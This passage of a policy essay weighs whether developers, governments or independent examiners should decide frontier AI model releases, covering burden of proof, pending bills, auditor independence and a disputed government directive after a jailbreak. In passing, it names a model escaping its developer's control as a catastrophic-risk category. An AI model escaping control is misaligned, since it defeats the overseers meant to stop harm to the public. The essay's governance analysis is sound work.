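| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can delay a release | Receives the company's reports |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Can request an outside review |
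| US executive order of 2 June | None | None, access is voluntary |
| US export controls | Yes, in practice | Through licence applications |
| European Commission | No approval in advance, but can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes |
| California | None yet | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| White House accord | None | None, audits are voluntary |

### The case for developers

Developers know their models best because they can inspect a model's internal calculations, read its traffic and test it without safeguards. Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading companies' safety claims are accurate. Developers' knowledge is a reason to involve them in any release decision, but a poor reason to let them decide alone, because much of their advantage comes from keeping information private. A law that gave examiners the same access would reduce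 that advantage.

Developers can also act quickly. A bill in the House of Representatives would give the government up to 60 days to review a model, which is longer than the seven weeks OpenAI took to launch GPT-6.2 after shelving GPT-6.1. The bill would also cover substantially modified models. If retraining safeguards counted as a substantial modification, a company might have to wait for permission to fix a jailbreak.

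The main objection to letting developers decide is that they profit from a release while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a release would earn the developer $300 million, give users $100 million of benefit, and cause everyone else $600 million of expected harm. Society would lose $200 million. If the developer had to pay for a tenth of the harm, it would still gain $240 million. It would lose money only if it had to pay for more than half.

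Courts can make developers pay for a larger share of the harm their models cause. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. But a hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attacker, and no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

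Letting each developer decide for itself can make a dangerous release more likely, even if developers ignore profit. Suppose five companies have each built a similar model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one company releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A regulator with the same error rate, making one decision for all five, would have only a 10% chance of allowing a release. The real difference would be smaller, because companies use similar tests and tend to make the same mistakes. But a regulator that was too cautious would delay access for all five companies' customers.

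Competition makes it harder for a careful developer to hold back a model. In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO test, argues that common rules would prevent a "race to the bottom". The companies increasingly agree that they shouldn't decide alone whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that the government should have authority to block models that independent tests find unsafe.

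### The case for governments

A government answers to hospitals and their patients as well as to a developer's customers. Voters can remove a government that accepts a risk on their behalf, but a patient whose records are stolen has no say in who sits on a company's board. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, therefore concludes that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

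Governments also have secret intelligence. The committee cites a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. Agencies that watch such people can better estimate how many will attempt an attack, while developers can mostly only guess. Some tests also require state secrets. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the House bill on reviews, says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

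But governments have trouble hiring enough people who understand frontier models. Although the UK's AI Security Institute is one of the strongest public testers, the Commons committee says its work still depends on access to talent and developers' voluntary cooperation.

Officials can also use their powers arbitrarily or for political reasons. Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who accepts that national security requires discretion but objects to "the absence of any meaningful process" in the Fable 5 directive. Commerce's letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger, so the company couldn't properly contest the finding or know what would satisfy officials. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its models. A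 week after the directive, Trump said he no longer considered the company a national security threat: "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe."

Sacks defended the directive by saying that a jailbreak letting people operate a "cyber weapon" had to be serious. That would be true if the jailbreak had given access to Fable 5's most dangerous abilities, but Amazon's researchers hadn't shown that it did. A fair process would have required officials to address that question before they acted or soon afterwards.

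Anthropic objected to the process, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term danger that the model would cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

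If this bill had been law in June, the Amazon report would almost certainly have been too weak to stop Fable 5. Anthropic is therefore proposing a power it could have successfully challenged in its own case. The proposal may still be right, but someone other than Anthropic should choose the threshold. As Baker Botts describes it, the threshold specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely, so a judge would have to decide whether a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $4 billion attack on hospitals counts as a foreseeable, near-term risk.

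The California recommendations would let officials issue emergency orders that take effect immediately, though developers could then challenge them in court. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. They would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger passed.

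For emergencies, California's approach is better than waiting for a judge. Attackers can use an exploit within hours, while a mistaken shutdown that a court soon reverses interrupts service for days. For an ordinary dispute about whether safeguards are adequate, there is time for a hearing first. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so secrecy doesn't rule out a review, although a developer who can't see the evidence will find it hard to answer.

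Federal and state governments also disagree about which of them should decide. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws. A company would then face one decision instead of 50, but if the federal government used its power badly or not at all, no state could step in. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reworked FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI oversight, would compromise by overriding only state laws less strict than its own rules.

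### The case for independent examiners

Examiners who work for neither the developer nor the government have less reason to approve a profitable model or punish an unpopular company. But their independence depends heavily on who pays them, and an auditor who fails a company's model may not get to test the next one. Rif Saurous, of the testing non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

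California's advisers suggest that officials, instead of companies, could assign evaluations to auditors. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those who lost their independence or fell behind technically. Companies could still pay the fees, as long as they couldn't choose who received them. This would reduce the pressure on auditors to please companies, though perhaps not for those who hope to work for one later.

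Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are considering an industry organisation to test models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokerage firms fund that regulator and must follow its rules, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI version would lack much of what makes the regulator effective if companies could leave whenever they disliked its findings.

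Even an independent examiner needs a standard to apply. If the company wrote that standard, a perfect audit may show only that the company followed its own lenient rules. ARI (2026), FAR.AI and other organisations made this argument in a September letter to Senate leaders, asking the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an anonymous proposal published in November, combines a public standard with inspectors inside the companies. Government science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be based on the US Department of Energy's categories of nuclear hazard and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access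 to their models, much as the government oversees large banks and nuclear plants.

These examiners would be independent of the developer but not of the government, so critics of the Fable directive might not trust them. The framework also doesn't specify whether an examiner could stop a release. AI hazards are harder to sort into levels than nuclear ones. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. But an unchanged model can become more dangerous if someone publishes a universal jailbreak or builds better tools around it.

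Placing the examiners inside the company still has a clear advantage. They could examine safeguards while engineers were building them, when fixing a problem is less disruptive than delaying a finished product. They would also see models that employees use before release, which an auditor arriving just before launch would miss.

### Who has to prove what

In several other dangerous industries, the company has to show that its product meets a safety standard. In the United States, a drug maker must convince the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective for its intended use before selling it. An aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a design complies with published rules. A company that wants to run a nuclear plant must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it meets the licensing requirements. The regulator can refuse approval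 if the evidence is inconclusive.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for AI. Suppose a model's expected harm is somewhere between $20 million and $2 billion a year and the legal limit is $300 million. The developer can't release the model if it has to show that the harm is below the limit, but it can if the government has to show that the harm is above it.

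Proposals in Washington place the burden very differently.

| Proposal | What someone has to show or do | If the question remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Charter Act | The developer of a high-risk system demonstrates its safety in a government testing facility | No release |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews the model, and the developer generally follows its recommendations | Release, if the review misses its deadline |
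| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department persuades a judge that the model is dangerous | Release |

The first is closest to drug approval. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework that Jayapal hasn't yet introduced as a bill. It would also require AI companies to obtain a charter, put union representatives on their boards, and stay out of search and social media. People could support a safety test without supporting the other requirements.

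Gottheimer introduced the second with Representative Mike Lawler in November. It sets a 30-day review that the government can extend once by 30 days, and it lets the developer release the model if the government doesn't finish in time. The deadline protects companies from an agency that delays a decision indefinitely. But if the NSA had too few reviewers, dangerous models could reach the public without a proper review. A longer extension for models that had already failed a test would reduce that danger without delaying the others.

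Hassan also wants to put the burden on developers. After the GAO test, she said companies shouldn't be able to release a new model until it is clear their safeguards would prevent the kind of exploitation the investigators achieved. Homeland Security Newswire reports that she promised an early hearing and possible mandatory testing before release. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, when Democrats take control of both houses, so her view could shape the law.

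If "prevent" means nobody could ever get past the safeguards, her rule would ban every frontier model. Rescorla concludes that it isn't practical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can turn to open-weight models anyway. A workable law would have to specify which attackers the safeguards must resist, how much effort they must withstand, and what chance of failure is acceptable. For example, it could require a developer to show that independent testers with no special access failed to get a viable attack plan in 100 hours. A model that passed might still have jailbreaks, but the developer would know what evidence it had to provide.

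Established industries also accept some risk. Drug regulators approve medicines with serious side effects when the benefits are large enough, and aviation rules accept a tiny chance of catastrophic failure. But these industries have reasonably stable test methods, which AI mostly lacks. A red-team result goes out of date as attackers adapt, so approval of a model would need an expiry date or a requirement to retest when someone reports a new kind of jailbreak.

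Aviation also shows how a company can regain control of a decision that formally belongs to its regulator. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and its officials didn't fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator with few experts would be tempted to rely on developers' staff in the same way.

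### Three tasks for different bodies

Deciding whether to release a model involves measuring its risk, setting a limit on how much risk is acceptable, and applying that limit to the model. Developers, governments and independent examiners are each good at different parts of this work, and the same body does not have to do all three.

Measuring a model's risk is technical work that other teams can check by repeating the tests. Setting the limit on acceptable risk is a judgement about whose safety to trade for whose benefit, so it belongs with people the public can remove. Applying the limit requires many quick, consistent decisions that can be appealed, which is ordinary work for a regulator.

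The Commons committee proposes almost exactly this division for the UK. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service if its operator couldn't control the risks. Australia announced a similar plan in November, but neither plan is law. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce Australia's rules, and its AI Safety Institute would provide expertise.

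In the invented hospital jailbreak example, testers estimate a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of a $4 billion attack. Ministers have already set the limit at 1 in 1,000, so the regulator allows the release. Somebody then publishes the jailbreak, the testers raise their estimate to 1 in 50, and the regulator suspends the model. The developer can appeal with evidence that 1 in 50 is too high, but it can't argue that hospitals should tolerate more risk. Nor can ministers quietly tighten the limit out of dislike for the company.

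In the Fable dispute, officials and Anthropic argued at the same time about the facts and about how much risk was acceptable. If separate bodies had handled these two questions, the US government's testers could have published a finding on the facts, and officials would then have had to apply an existing limit.

The separation can't be complete, because measurement also involves judgement. Testers must choose which attackers to imitate and how to account for jailbreaks they may have missed, and cautious choices could raise an estimate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500. Ministers would need to set rules for these choices as well as the limit. The bodies would also draw on the same small group of experts. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, has worked on testing frontier models for the US government. His experience should help the committee, but if people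 often move between developers and their overseers, formal separation will be less effective.

Politicians may also refuse to set a numerical limit on risk, since any limit above zero means accepting that some people could die. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have published such limits for decades. If politicians don't set a limit, the regulator or the developer will, probably without saying so.

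A decision at release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That breach began in a test of an unreleased model, but the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. The Commons committee wants its regulator to be able to pause high-risk training and testing as well.

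No national regulator can decide for the whole world. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a British regulator could keep a model off the UK market but couldn't stop its developer from releasing it elsewhere. The regulator would still have some influence over a hosted model, because blocking it would lose the developer its British customers. If a foreign developer published the weights, people in Britain could download them even if the regulator had blocked the model.
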